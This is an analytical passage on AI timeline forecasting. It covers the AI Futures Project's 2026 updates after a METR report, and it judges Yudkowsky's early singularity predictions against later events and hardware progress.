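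METR's report had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

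Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the main model's runs that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. None of these methods compares a computer with a brain. The main model uses "effective compute", which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it combines hardware and design in one quantity.

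These dates deserve some caution because the group's forecasts have changed considerably within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the pace of their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved one author's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The group's August forecasts changed little, and even the most aggressive of them gave less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration that METR's report implied three months later. The forecasters say they don't yet know why their model was wrong. The November forecast therefore depends heavily on one report about one company, much of which the public cannot read.

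### The old dates and what happened

Yudkowsky's early dates can now be compared with events.

| Date | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2010 | target in *The Plan to Singularity* | nobody built a seed AI |
| 2020 | his estimate in 2000 for transhuman AI without special effort | GPT-3 appeared, far from transhuman |
| about 2025 | brain estimate and Moore's law, 1996 | AI was improving quickly, but there was no singularity |

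The target is the hardest to judge. It was not a forecast, so missing it does not prove a forecast wrong. But Yudkowsky had thought a determined project could meet it, and his Institute did not come close.

The date of 2025 looks the most accurate. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the six-line calculation Yudkowsky made as a teenager will have been only two or three years off after three decades. But the prediction has not come true yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, which is far below transhuman.

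Even an exactly correct prediction would be weak evidence for the method. Other plausible inputs move its date to as early as 2004 or as late as 2034, so at least one version of it was likely to be close to the truth. Between 1996 and 2001, Yudkowsky also predicted several different years. If someone picks five years at random between 2000 and 2040, the chance that at least one falls within three years of a given date in the middle of that range is about 60%.

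Yudkowsky gave almost no basis for his estimate of 2020, yet it was only five years earlier than the date he had calculated. If AI passes human ability in 2027, the estimate will have been nearly as accurate as the calculation, and Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 will have been more accurate than either because it includes that year.

Even if Yudkowsky's 1996 date proves right, he may have been wrong about the cause. His date depended on computer speeds doubling faster and faster. In 2026 the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, which is fast but not the runaway process he described. The acceleration that METR reported was in what developers achieved with their chips.

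Yudkowsky's hardware forecast is a better test of his reasoning than his final date, and it counts against him. He expected computers to reach 10^17 operations per second in late 2021 and a singularity to follow three years later. The Summit supercomputer reached that speed in 2018, so by his own reasoning the singularity should have come in 2021. His final date looks as good as it does only because he underestimated how quickly supercomputers would improve.
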